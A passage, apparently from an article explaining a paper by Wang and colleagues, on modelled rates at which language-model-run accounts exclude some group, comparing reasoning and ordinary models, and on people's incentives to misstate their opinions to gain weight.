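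The paper also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, make exclusion more common. Among models with about 4 billion parameters, some group was excluded in 4.5% of the tested settings with a reasoning model and 0.5% with an ordinary one. But these figures cover only equilibria in which every group gets some weight. The paper's numbers imply that no such equilibrium exists in about 55% of the settings for the ordinary model and 10% for the reasoning model. In those settings, at least one account ignores some group completely, so counting them could reverse the comparison. At about 7 billion parameters, this problem is much smaller, and the reasoning model still excludes some group more often (3.7% of settings, against 0.2%).

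Raising the reward for standing out greatly reduced exclusion in one example. All these figures come from the formula, and nobody observed language models choosing groups this way.

Wang and colleagues take people's stated opinions as given. If accounts chose whom to represent, people would have a reason to misstate those opinions. Under this formula, a group gains weight by looking larger, which it could do with fake accounts, or by seeming to disagree less with others. A group at risk of exclusion might therefore *understate* its views, and the accounts would then represent a milder position than the group holds. People who share a machine that averages their views gain by exaggerating them instead.
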